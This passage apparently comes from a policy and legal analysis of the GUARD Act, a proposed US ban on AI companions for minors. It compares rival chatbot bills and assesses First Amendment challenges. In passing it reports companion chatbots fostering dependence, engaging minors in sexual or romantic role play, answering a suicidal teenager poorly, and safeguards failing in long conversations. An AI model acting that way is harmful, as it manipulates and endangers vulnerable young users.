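Supporters of a ban see the simulated relationship as a danger in itself. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley lists "emotional companions" among the things the bill would protect children from, alongside sexual content and inducement to self-harm. On this view, making a companion polite and safe in a crisis would not remove the danger.

The developmental argument is that adolescents are still learning to handle rejection and disagreement, and that a companion that always has time for them and rarely objects gives them little practice. In a June 2025 health advisory, the American Psychological Association warned that adolescents may be less likely than adults to question a chatbot that presents itself as a friend or mentor. It recommended safeguards against manipulation and dependence, but not a general ban. Common Sense Media had gone further that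 spring, advising that nobody under 18 use companions.

ITIF replies that most young people use companions as a tool and don't mistake them for friends. Common Sense Media's survey partly supports this. It found that 80% of companion users spent more time with real friends than with companions. But only 46% of the teenagers surveyed saw companions mainly as tools, and 9% said they had used one as a friend.

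Supporters could answer that the ban exists for the minority who grow attached. In a 2025 survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, Yutong Zhang and colleagues found that people with fewer friends were more likely to turn to chatbots for companionship, and that this use was associated with lower well-being. But companions might also matter most to these people. ITIF says young people use them to practice social skills and get support with less pressure than in person. A ban would take both the risk and the support away from an isolated 15-year-old, and no good study of minors shows which is greater.

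ITIF also objects to a single age limit, because a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old differ in maturity. A fixed age is easier to enforce than a judgment about each child, which is why the law uses one for alcohol and gambling. But researchers have much better evidence about how alcohol affects teenagers than about how companion chatbots do, so a ban for under-18s is mostly a precaution. Such a ban is easier to defend for a flirtatious character that rewards daily visits than for a tutoring chatbot that remembers personal details about a pupil.

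### Whether companies would fix the problems themselves

Lawmakers have reason to doubt companies' own rules. Reuters revealed in August 2025 that an internal Meta document had allowed the company's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was real and removed the passage after reporters asked about it. Other companies added safeguards after families sued. Character.AI announced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024, less than two months after Garcia sued, and OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued.

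Opponents of a ban could read the same history as proof that lawsuits work, because courts can address a particular failure without barring every minor from a type of product. But a family can sue only after a child has been hurt.

Ambrose, writing for ITIF, recommends industry standards but accepts that child suicides and other recent events establish "a clear need" for regulation, so ITIF's dispute with Hawley is about what to regulate. Her proposed rules include setting standards for chatbots that offer licensed professional services, dealing with conversations about suicide, and discouraging the misuse of fictional characters popular with children.

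Companies have sought exemptions from state chatbot laws, and a supporter of a federal ban could argue that detailed rules give lobbyists more opportunities to add exemptions. But the GUARD Act's history shows that a ban also needs detailed definitions.

### Whether parents could decide instead

ITIF's strongest complaint may be that the bill gives parents no say. ITIF wants lawmakers to help parents adjust their children's access as the children grow up. Ambrose proposes a "child flag", a setting that parents could turn on when they set up a device. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block the child. Adults would not have to prove their age, because apps and websites would treat a device without the flag as an adult's.

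The flag protects only children whose parents turn it on. Existing parental controls have the same problem. A teenager has to accept the invitation that links his ChatGPT account to a parent's, and he can get around the link by opening another account. Parents also have to know that their teenager uses chatbots. In Pew's survey, 51% of parents said their teenager did, while 64% of teenagers said they used them.

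Teenagers could also get around the ban by using an older brother's license or a mother's phone. The ban differs from parental controls mainly in its effect on children whose parents do nothing. The GUARD Act would lock these children out of companions, while parental controls would leave them with the fewest limits. But the ban would also overrule attentive parents who have decided that a companion is good for their child. A law could avoid much of this conflict by barring minors unless a parent consents, but the sponsors did not choose that option.

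Parental control can also harm a teenager. A gay 16-year-old might confide in a chatbot because he can't talk to his parents. If they can read his conversations, he loses the privacy that made the chatbot useful. Supporters of parental control seldom address this, but a ban would not help him either.

### Lost help and worse alternatives

A ban could also take away help that young people value. In McBain and colleagues' survey, 93% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice found it helpful. Advice that feels helpful isn't always good, as Clark's tests show. But many of these young people might otherwise get no advice, since many American teenagers with depression get no treatment.

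Critics also expect teenagers to move to services that ignore the law. The best evidence comes from age checks on pornography sites. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), David Lang and colleagues found that in American states that introduced such checks, searches for the largest compliant site fell by 51%, while searches for a large noncompliant site rose by 48%. Searches for VPNs, which hide a user's location, rose by 24%. The researchers could not separate minors from adults, and many of the people who moved were probably adults who didn't want to show ID.

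Companions may differ from pornography because people get attached to a particular one. Teenagers who were only curious would have little reason to look for a replacement, and Common Sense Media found that entertainment and curiosity were the most common reasons for using companions. Those who missed their companion most would be the most likely to look for another. A ban could therefore considerably reduce the number of minors using companions while sending some of the most dependent ones to services with weaker safeguards.

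The tests found specific failures, such as sexual role play and poor answers to a suicidal teenager, so they support rules about what chatbots may do with minors more strongly than a ban on the relationship. Supporters of a ban can reasonably reply that such rules work only if the safeguards do, and that safeguards can break down in a long conversation, as they did with Grok's red panda. Most of the rival bills nevertheless take the rules-based approach.

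### How the rival bills treat minors

The main Senate alternative is the CHATBOT Act (S. 4407). Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced it with John Curtis and Adam Schiff on 28 April 2026, two days before Cruz voted for the GUARD Act in the Judiciary Committee. The introduced text, the U.S. Senate's *Children’s Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act* (2026), would require family accounts for children under 13 and a parent's consent before anyone aged 13 to 17 could open an account. Mitchell (2026), in *Hawley’s AI Chatbot Bill Expected to Pass Committee*, described the bill incompletely, as limiting chatbots for children under 13 rather than 18.

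A family account would let parents limit the child's time, switch off notifications and disable badges or other rewards for frequent use. Parents of teenagers could choose a family account or just give consent. If they just gave consent, the company would lock the settings at their protective defaults. The company would also have to close existing accounts that it knew belonged to minors who lacked the required parental approval. Unlike the GUARD Act, the bill would give those users 90 days to request a copy of their data.

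The CHATBOT Act does not require companies to verify ages. Its duties would apply when a company knows that a user is a minor or when the circumstances make it obvious. A minor who entered a false birth date could therefore go undetected until something else made his age clear. The Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* argues that the bill would still make platforms collect more sensitive data about their users. A company that wanted to be sure it wasn't missing minors would have some reason to check ages, though far less than a companion provider would have under the GUARD Act.

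As introduced, the CHATBOT Act is in some ways stricter than the GUARD Act. It would require parental consent before a 16-year-old could open an account with an ordinary AI assistant, which the GUARD Act would let her use freely. But it covers only services whose "primary function" is providing a chatbot, so it might not cover Meta's AI characters inside Instagram. It also exempts products limited to education, probably including many of the AI tutors whose status under the GUARD Act is uncertain.

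Curtis and Schiff also introduced their own bill, the SAFE KIDS Act (S. 4855), in June. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) defines an "age signal" as machine-readable information about whether a user has turned 18. According to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026), companies would have to assess risks before offering a chatbot to children and undergo a yearly independent audit. The bill would also prohibit a chatbot from mimicking human emotions to isolate children or make them unhealthily dependent. This provision comes closest to the GUARD Act's concern about relationships, but it would allow a friendly character that did neither.

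Andy Kim and Jon Husted announced the CHAT Act 2.0 in July. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reports that the bill would require age verification and parental controls, and would bar companions from romantic or emotionally manipulative conversations with minors. It would set different standards for educational, companion and health chatbots. The GUARD Act does not set separate standards, which is one reason it handles tutors and therapy apps poorly.

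The chatbot provisions of the KIDS Act, the package the House passed in June, are the mildest of the group. According to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*, the committee version would have required chatbots to disclose that they were AI and advise children to take a break after three hours, and would have barred them from posing as doctors or therapists. The final bill also requires parental controls for chatbots. Roll Call reports that a late compromise removed a requirement for verifiable parental consent and let states keep stricter laws.

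| Bill | Age limit | Main mechanism | Enforcement or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act, reported text | 18 | Ban on AI companions; age checks for all their users | Fines sought by the US Attorney General; state injunctions |
| CHATBOT Act, as introduced | 13 for family accounts; 18 for parental consent | Parental controls and protective default settings | Federal Trade Commission |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Age signal set at 18 | Risk assessments; no fostering of unhealthy dependence | Annual independent audits |
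| CHAT Act 2.0 | Minors | Age checks, parental controls, no romantic conversation | Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general |
| KIDS Act, chatbot provisions | Minors | Disclosures, break reminders and parental controls | Federal and state officials |

Suppose a 15-year-old talks every night to a chatbot that plays her boyfriend on a companion app. The GUARD Act would bar her from using it. The CHATBOT Act would let her continue if a parent agreed, and the CHAT Act 2.0 would let her keep talking to the character as long as the romance stopped. The KIDS Act would allow the romance, but the chatbot would have to remind her to take a break after three hours.

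The CHATBOT Act has the broadest range of declared supporters. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* lists the American Federation of Teachers and the American Counseling Association alongside several conservative groups. Mitchell reports that OpenAI also supports the bill. OpenAI's support might mean that the bill is workable or that it would place little burden on the company, and probably both are partly true.

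### What the Commerce Committee approved in August

The Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, took up several children's bills on 5 August 2026. According to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, it approved three bills on chatbots or AI toys by voice vote: the CHATBOT Act, Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act (S. 4199) and the Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act (S. 5171).

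The committee adopted a substitute for the CHATBOT Act and two amendments from Kim. Senator John Curtis's office says the new version includes parts of the SAFE KIDS Act, such as regular reminders that the chatbot is an AI and bans on giving minors obscene material or materially helping them attempt suicide. Its list doesn't include that act's rule against fostering emotional dependence.

Curtis's office also says chatbot providers would have to notify a parent if a minor asked about suicide. At the meeting, Cruz described a narrower duty that applies when the minor is connected to a family account. Under his description, a company might not have to alert the parents of a 16-year-old who had consented to an ordinary account.

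The Youth AI Privacy Act would ban advertising to minors through chatbots and limit how long a chatbot could remember what they had told it. Liu (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*, reports that senators disagreed about the memory limit. Cruz wanted parents to be able to allow a longer period, because a chatbot that remembers is more useful for tasks such as learning a language. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that unlimited memory put children at risk. A strict limit would restrict one of the features that most make an assistant resemble a companion, while still letting minors use the assistant.

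The committee weakened Markey's bill before approving it. EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) notes that members removed private individuals' right to sue, though EPIC still supports the bill.

The toy bill would order a study by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine and a joint action plan from two federal agencies, but would not restrict any product. This is far more cautious than the GUARD Act, which would probably ban many talking toys before the study was finished.

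The committee did not act on the SAFE KIDS Act or the CHAT Act 2.0 as separate bills that day. None of the three measures it approved appears to have had a Senate floor vote by early December. Modern Action, a site that tracks legislation, lists the committee's approval as the CHATBOT Act's latest action. The KIDS Act still needs to pass the Senate, where members of both parties have called it too weak. Birnbaum (2026), in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*, reported that the two chambers planned to negotiate a compromise in the fall, but they do not appear to have agreed on a text. These bills and the GUARD Act will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

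## Whether the ban would survive a First Amendment challenge

The First Amendment bars Congress from "abridging the freedom of speech". If the GUARD Act became law, a trade association, a companion chatbot company or a teenager would probably ask a federal court to block it before it took effect. The court would first have to decide whether companion chatbot conversations are protected speech.

### What the *Garcia* order decided

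Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death produced the best-known ruling on this question. Character Technologies and Google asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing in part that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) notes that the companies compared the chatbot's characters to computer-controlled characters in video games. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in Orlando let most of the claims proceed.

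Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output is speech "at this stage". She thought the answer depended on "how Character A.I. is similar to the other mediums" that the First Amendment protects, and that the companies had not explained this. She left the question open, so Courthouse News, which quotes that passage, went too far when it reported that she had found the company's language models not to be speech.

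She did decide that the companies could invoke their users' right to receive the chatbot's output. She also allowed product-liability claims over defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, but not over the "ideas or expressions" in it (Goldman, 2025, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*).

The order does not bind other courts, and the January 2026 settlement ended the case before Conway could reconsider the question with more evidence. In July, Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* (2026) found that courts had still given no definitive guidance. The next ruling could come from a suit over the shooting at Florida State University, in which a victim's widow has asked a federal court to reject OpenAI's First Amendment defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

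### Whether a chatbot's words are speech

The argument against First Amendment protection is that a chatbot's output isn't speech, because nobody intends to communicate anything through it. Columbia Journalism Review cites a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues that described a language model as stitching words together by probability "without any reference to meaning".

In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) argues that AI output is speech rather than conduct, and that protecting it is better than letting the government decide what an AI may say. If a chatbot's words had no protection, Congress could forbid chatbots from criticizing senators. FIRE, a free speech group, told the court in Garcia's case that the order broke with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. Goldman, a law professor, thinks words strung together are obviously speech and that the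 only real question is who is speaking.

The argument about intent is weaker for companions than for a plain assistant, because people write much of a companion's character. On Character.AI, for example, a user might decide that a detective is gruff and afraid of dogs, and the company trains the model that plays him. A listener's right to receive speech also doesn't depend on whether the speaker has rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask in writing before the post office would deliver communist propaganda mailed to them from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the people receiving the mail, not those of the foreign governments sending it.

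Companies have another reason to rely on their listeners' rights. A company that calls a chatbot's words its own speech may find it harder to disclaim them when someone sues over them. Goldman suggests that this may be why the defendants in Garcia's case emphasized users' rights. Companies do face such suits. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that a court refused in July to dismiss a suit over false statements by Google's AI.

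Minors have First Amendment rights. The government can block their access to sexual material that adults may see, but the Supreme Court has said the government has no "free-floating power" to restrict the ideas that reach them. It is less clear who may assert those rights in court. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), a case about an Ohio social media law, two of three Sixth Circuit judges held that the trade group NetChoice could not sue on behalf of the minors who use its members' sites. Teenagers can sue on their own behalf, as two did through adult representatives when they challenged a Texas law on app stores.

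A court would therefore probably treat at least some companion chat as protected speech, though no precedent requires it to.

### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

Courts judge most laws that restrict speech under one of two tests. Strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, requires the government to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is the least restrictive way to do so. Intermediate scrutiny requires that the law serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A law can pass intermediate scrutiny even if a less restrictive law would also have worked.

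A law that restricts speech because of its content usually faces strict scrutiny. If companion chat were not speech and the law burdened no other speech, the government would need only a rational reason for the ban, and the ban would almost certainly survive.

Two Supreme Court decisions on children point in opposite directions. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down a California law that banned selling or renting violent video games to minors. The majority applied strict scrutiny and refused to add violent speech to the categories that are unprotected for children. California had argued that games are different because players take part in them. The majority replied that readers of choose-your-own-adventure books had been deciding the plot for decades.

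In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. Minors have no right to see such material, so Texas could keep them out. The majority treated the burden on adults as incidental and applied intermediate scrutiny.

*Brown* is the closer match for most companion chat, which covers topics such as homework, football and fantasy stories and would be lawful for a child to read in a book. Like many game characters, a companion is also fictional and responds to what the user does. But California's law targeted violent content, while the GUARD Act's sponsors are worried about the relationships children form with chatbots. Nobody scripts a companion's replies in advance, and no game in 2011 could hold a conversation with a lonely child about his day and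 remember what he said. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed with the result in *Brown* but not its reasoning, warned against assuming that a new technology is just like older media.

*Paxton* would strongly support a law limited to companions that engage in sexual role play, but it gives much less support to a ban that also covers nonsexual companions, such as a talking bear.

### Content or design

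The government would argue that the Act defines AI companions by their behavior, such as maintaining a persistent persona and a sustained relationship, regardless of the subjects they discuss or the opinions they express.

Opponents would answer that nobody can tell whether a chatbot is a companion without reading its words, because statements like "I missed you" count toward the definition and train times do not. ITIF argues that the ban is not content-neutral and is therefore unlikely to hold up in court. The lead opinion in the Sixth Circuit supports this view. In it, Judge Eric Clay found the Ohio law content-based because its coverage depended partly on a site's subject matter, music and celebrities. A definition based on whether a chatbot suggests affection or plays a "fictional character" also depends on content.

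The manager's amendment made the ban harder for the government to defend by removing the design test. The government could more easily defend a law that listed features such as streaks, notifications and long-term memory.

A recent California ruling shows how a defense of the ban might work. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* that Judge Edward Davila distinguished between moderating content, which can express a platform's values, and personalizing a feed. He called a personalized feed "merely a mirror" of what users seem to like. A companion chatbot also adapts to its user, but it produces the words itself instead of ranking other people's posts. xAI also chose to make its companion Ani flirtatious, which seems closer to writing a character than to predicting what a user will click.

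Other judges have been less willing to separate design from speech. An Arkansas law barred platforms from using features they knew could have certain harmful effects. A judge blocked it because it prohibited too much protected speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025). Goldman cites an Illinois court that rejected claims over addictive features of Roblox and wrote that protections "do not disappear simply because expression is impactful".

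The government could also argue that the ban regulates commerce. In *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026), the Fifth Circuit let Texas enforce a law requiring age checks and parental consent for app downloads. It reasoned that app listings propose commercial transactions, even when the user provides data instead of money, so intermediate scrutiny applies "at most". One of the three judges agreed with the result but did not join the reasoning. ITIF's *Amicus Brief to the Supreme Court of the United States* (2026) objects that app stores give people access to a vast amount of fully protected speech.

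Even if the Fifth Circuit is right about app stores, its reasoning applies better to a companion chatbot's subscription page than to its conversations. A chatbot that comforts a girl after a breakup isn't offering to sell her anything unless it also brings up a paid subscription.

### Thayer's argument for the ban

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, thinks the government would have a strong chance of winning. He told Medill News Service that AI companies will try the First Amendment defense that worked for social media companies, but that AI companies have "more of a diluted" speech interest. He does not think AI chatbots and social media are comparable.

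The strongest support for his distinction is that social media carries other people's speech. A teenager who loses her social media account can't post, read her friends' messages there or join a political argument. If she loses a companion chatbot, she can still talk to everyone she knows and, under the reported text, to any chatbot that isn't a companion. A court could reasonably find that the ban does less damage to public debate than a ban on social media accounts would.

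But the First Amendment protects more than public debate, including novels and games, which a child often enjoys alone. A shy 16-year-old may tell a companion chatbot things she would tell nobody else, and her words are speech too. EFF argues that the bill burdens "the right to speak, read, and interact online". Thayer's argument therefore gives a court a reason to choose a milder test, but the court would still have to test the ban.

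### How courts have treated similar state laws

Since late 2025, judges have ruled on many state laws that restrict minors' access to social media and apps. The table shows nine of them, none of which is about companion chatbots. Appeals may have changed some of the results.

| State law | Restriction | Ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | No accounts for under-14s on certain platforms; parental consent at 14 and 15 | Appeals court, November 2025 | Enforcement allowed during the appeal |
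| Arkansas, Act 901 | No features that platforms know can cause certain harms | Trial court, December 2025 | Blocked |
| Louisiana | Age checks and limits on minors' accounts | Trial court, December 2025 | Permanently blocked for major platforms |
| Virginia | Daily time limits for minors | Trial court, February 2026 | Blocked |
| Arkansas, Act 900 | Rules on minors' access to social media | Trial court, April 2026 | Blocked |
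| Texas | Age checks and parental consent for app downloads | Appeals court, June 2026 | Enforcement allowed during the appeal |
| Ohio | Parental consent for under-16s on social media | Appeals court, June 2026 | Upheld, 2–1 |
| Nebraska | Age checks, parental consent and a dashboard for parents | Trial court, June 2026 | Blocked except for the dashboard |
| California | Limits on personalized feeds for minors | Trial court, August 2026 | Request to block refused |

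Trial judges usually blocked the laws in this group, while all three appeals courts sided with the state. The Florida ruling may help the GUARD Act most, because Florida's law shuts out children under 14 even if their parents approve. But Florida defined the platforms largely by features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay, which made its law easier to present as content-neutral.

The Supreme Court has not settled whether such a ban would be constitutional. On 6 July 2026, Justice Samuel Alito refused to block Texas's age-verification law for app stores in one-sentence orders, according to the Associated Press' *Supreme Court won't block Texas from enforcing law requiring age verification* (2026). Michigan Public's *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores* (2026) points out that this doesn't necessarily mean the law is constitutional. In August 2025, for example,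 the Court let Mississippi enforce a social media law even though Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that it was probably unconstitutional.

The Ohio ruling is also narrower than the vote suggests. Clay thought the law passed strict scrutiny, and the dissenting judge thought it failed. The third judge, Alice Batchelder, voted to uphold the law without deciding that question, because NetChoice had not analyzed enough of the law's applications. Calvert (2026), in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, called the outcome an unusual setback for NetChoice. So (2026), in *Split Cincinnati court rules to reinstate Ohio law on parental consent*, reported that the group planned to appeal.

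### Whether the evidence would be enough

Congress would declare in the bill's findings that protecting children from AI companions is "a compelling governmental interest", the phrase courts use in strict scrutiny. The declaration would add little to the government's case, because courts already accept that protecting children's well-being is compelling, and they decide for themselves whether the government has shown a real problem that the law would reduce.

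In *Brown*, California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors. Its studies found at best small correlations, such as children making louder noises for a few minutes after playing. In the Ohio case, Clay accepted evidence that fell short of proving causation. He relied on a Surgeon General's advisory and on research connecting social media with depression and other serious harms, and found the link "neither novel nor implausible".

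In one respect, the evidence on companions is stronger than California's was in *Brown*, because it includes a randomized experiment on attachment, though only with adults. The government also has chat logs from individual tragedies. A judge who followed Clay would probably accept this evidence, while one who applied *Brown* strictly might not.

Good evidence that companion chatbots harm minors would not be enough by itself to save the ban. Bloomberg Law's *Louisiana Social Media Age Gate Law Hit by Permanent Injunction* (2025) reports that a judge found Louisiana's law too broad even if social media harms minors.

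### Whether a flat ban goes too far

The ban's greatest weakness under strict scrutiny is probably that it would not let parents consent to their children using AI companions. The Supreme Court struck down California's violent video game law even though it let parents buy the games for their children.

The Court in *Brown* said California's law restricted too much speech because it covered children whose parents saw no harm in the games. It also said the law restricted too little, because children could still have supposedly dangerous games if a relative approved. A flat ban avoids the second criticism but makes the first one worse.

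The Ohio ruling doesn't solve this problem for the government. Clay called parental consent a "marginal burden" and reasoned that a parent's involvement would itself make social media safer. That reasoning supports the CHATBOT Act, which would require parental consent, better than it supports the GUARD Act, which would bar minors from using a companion even if their parents had reviewed and approved it.

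Age checks also burden adults. In *Paxton*, the Court could treat that burden as incidental because the state was keeping minors from something they had no right to see. If minors have a right to use a nonsexual companion, the check burdens speech that is lawful for everyone. Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights*, which criticizes the introduced text, raises the same objection about anonymous speech as the Cato Institute's Huddleston. Anonymity may be especially important to adults who use companions because their conversations can be very private.

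Opponents would then list milder rules that Congress could have chosen, such as the parental controls, limits on romantic conversation and crisis safeguards that members of the same Congress have proposed. ITIF would add better information about the kinds of conversations a companion might have with a child. States have lost on this point before. JURIST's *US federal court blocks Texas app store age verification law* (2025) reports that the trial judge blocked the law because Texas hadn't proved it was using the least restrictive means, though the Fifth Circuit later found that he had probably applied the wrong test. MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026) reports that a judge in Nebraska blocked age checks and parental consent but left in place a dashboard for monitoring a child's messages.

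The government could reply that these alternatives don't work well enough. Ohio successfully argued that telling parents about existing controls would not protect children whose parents don't know which sites they use. For companion chatbots, the government could point to safeguards that failed in long conversations. This is a fair answer to parental controls alone, but it is less convincing against a rule that combines parental consent with a ban on sexual and romantic role play.

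A law can also fail strict scrutiny if it leaves too much of the danger unaddressed. Privacy World's *Federal judge enjoins enforcement of Texas app store age verification law* (2025) notes that the judge faulted the Texas law for ignoring harmful content in apps preinstalled on phones. The GUARD Act would bar minors from using a polite AI bear that tells stories, but let them use a general-purpose assistant that gives dangerous advice, as long as it isn't a companion. The bill's criminal provisions cover some of that advice, which helps the government, but they don't justify keeping minors from the bear.

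Courts have also blocked rules milder than a ban. DLA Piper's *Virginia's social media time-limit law for minors blocked* (2026) describes the ruling against daily limits, and Axios' *Court temporarily blocks state's social media law* (2026) reports that a judge found Arkansas's Act 900 likely unconstitutional.

The ban would probably fail strict scrutiny as applied to tutors, storytellers and other harmless characters. It would have a much better chance under intermediate scrutiny, because the government would not have to choose the least restrictive rule and minors could still use other chatbots. The ban should survive either test as applied to sexual role play with minors.

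### Challenging the whole ban or one use of it

A company could ask a court to strike down the entire ban (a facial challenge) or only to stop the government from applying it to a particular product. Facial challenges have become harder since *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court required First Amendment challengers to show that a law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones.

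For the GUARD Act, this would mean determining which companion chatbots the ban could validly cover. If most companions engaged in sexual role play with anyone who asked, the ban might have mostly valid applications, even though it also covered bedtime stories. The maker of a homework tutor would do better to challenge the ban's application to its own product. It could use its chat logs to show the judge what the tutor says.

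A successful challenge might not protect companies that weren't part of the case. The Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that federal judges generally may not block a law for people who aren't part of the case before them. The Fifth Circuit applied that rule in a Texas case, finding that an injunction should cover only the plaintiffs and the identified members of the trade group that sued. A small tutoring company outside the group would have to join it, file its own suit or hope that the government didn't enforce the law against it.

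### Whether "AI companion" is too vague

A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. The rule comes from due process, but courts apply it more strictly to laws that affect speech, because people who are unsure what is forbidden may say less than the law allows. EFF makes this kind of argument when it warns about over-restriction.

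The definition's weakest term is "social entity". As the Sixth Circuit noted, the Supreme Court has struck down laws that rest on subjective judgments "without statutory definitions, narrowing context, or settled legal meanings". "Social entity" has no statutory definition or settled legal meaning, and only the two terms beside it in limb (B) provide narrowing context. It is also unclear whether an "emotional interaction" must be sustained, which could matter more in practice because it affects every large assistant.

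Courts tolerate some uncertainty in a law's wording. In the Texas case, the trial judge found two provisions too vague, including a duty to report significant changes to an app. The Fifth Circuit disagreed, partly because courts have long interpreted phrases such as "material change". Courts don't have similar experience interpreting "social entity".

Courts are more forgiving of a law that carries only civil penalties and applies only to people who know what they are doing. The ban's penalties are civil, but the government would not have to prove that a company knew its product was a companion. The fine of $250,000 per violation is also large enough to make a lack of fair notice a serious problem. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside a fine of about $1.24 million against ABC television stations over brief nudity because the regulator had not given fair notice of its rule.

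A vagueness challenge to the entire ban would still be difficult. The Sixth Circuit required NetChoice to show that Ohio's law was vague in all of its applications, and Replika's owner would struggle to argue that it doesn't know it offers a companion. The maker of a tutor that remembers what a pupil confides in it would have a much stronger argument.

The government could strengthen its case by accepting the narrower reading in court. If it agreed that "sustained" applies to emotional interaction and that a "social entity" must present itself as a friend or partner, a judge could accept those limits and uphold the law. Companies would then know what the law covers, as they wanted, but possibly only after paying for a lawsuit.

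The bill's two crimes are less vulnerable to this challenge because they don't depend on the term "AI companion" and require knowledge or reckless disregard. Reason Foundation's criticism that the criminal standard was vague addressed the bill as introduced, which would have punished companies for a chatbot that merely "poses a risk".

### What the severability clause would save

The amendment added a severability clause, which tells courts to keep the rest of a law if they strike down part of it. The U.S. Senate text covers both provisions and applications, so a court could strike down one section, or rule that the ban can't apply to a certain kind of product and leave it in force for others.

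Courts usually follow severability clauses if what remains can work as a law. If both the ban and the age checks were struck down, the disclosure duties and the two crimes would remain, because they don't depend on either provision. A court would probably uphold the required notice that a chatbot is an AI, because the government has more freedom to require companies to state plain facts about their products. The notice that a chatbot provides no psychological services would be harder to defend for a therapy app that does provide them.

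Striking down only section 6, which contains the ban, might change little. Section 5 would still require an age check for every companion account, and a 15-year-old could not pass it, so challengers would need to contest both sections.

A court could also remove the words about "emotional disclosures" from the definition if it found them too broad, and leave the ban in place for chatbots that show persistent affection or play a lasting character. The ban would then be unlikely to cover most general-purpose assistants, but it would still cover Character.AI and Replika.

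The clause would not let a court write new rules. A judge who thought the ban would be constitutional with parental consent could not add a consent procedure. The judge would have to block the ban to the extent it was invalid and leave it to Congress to pass a new version.
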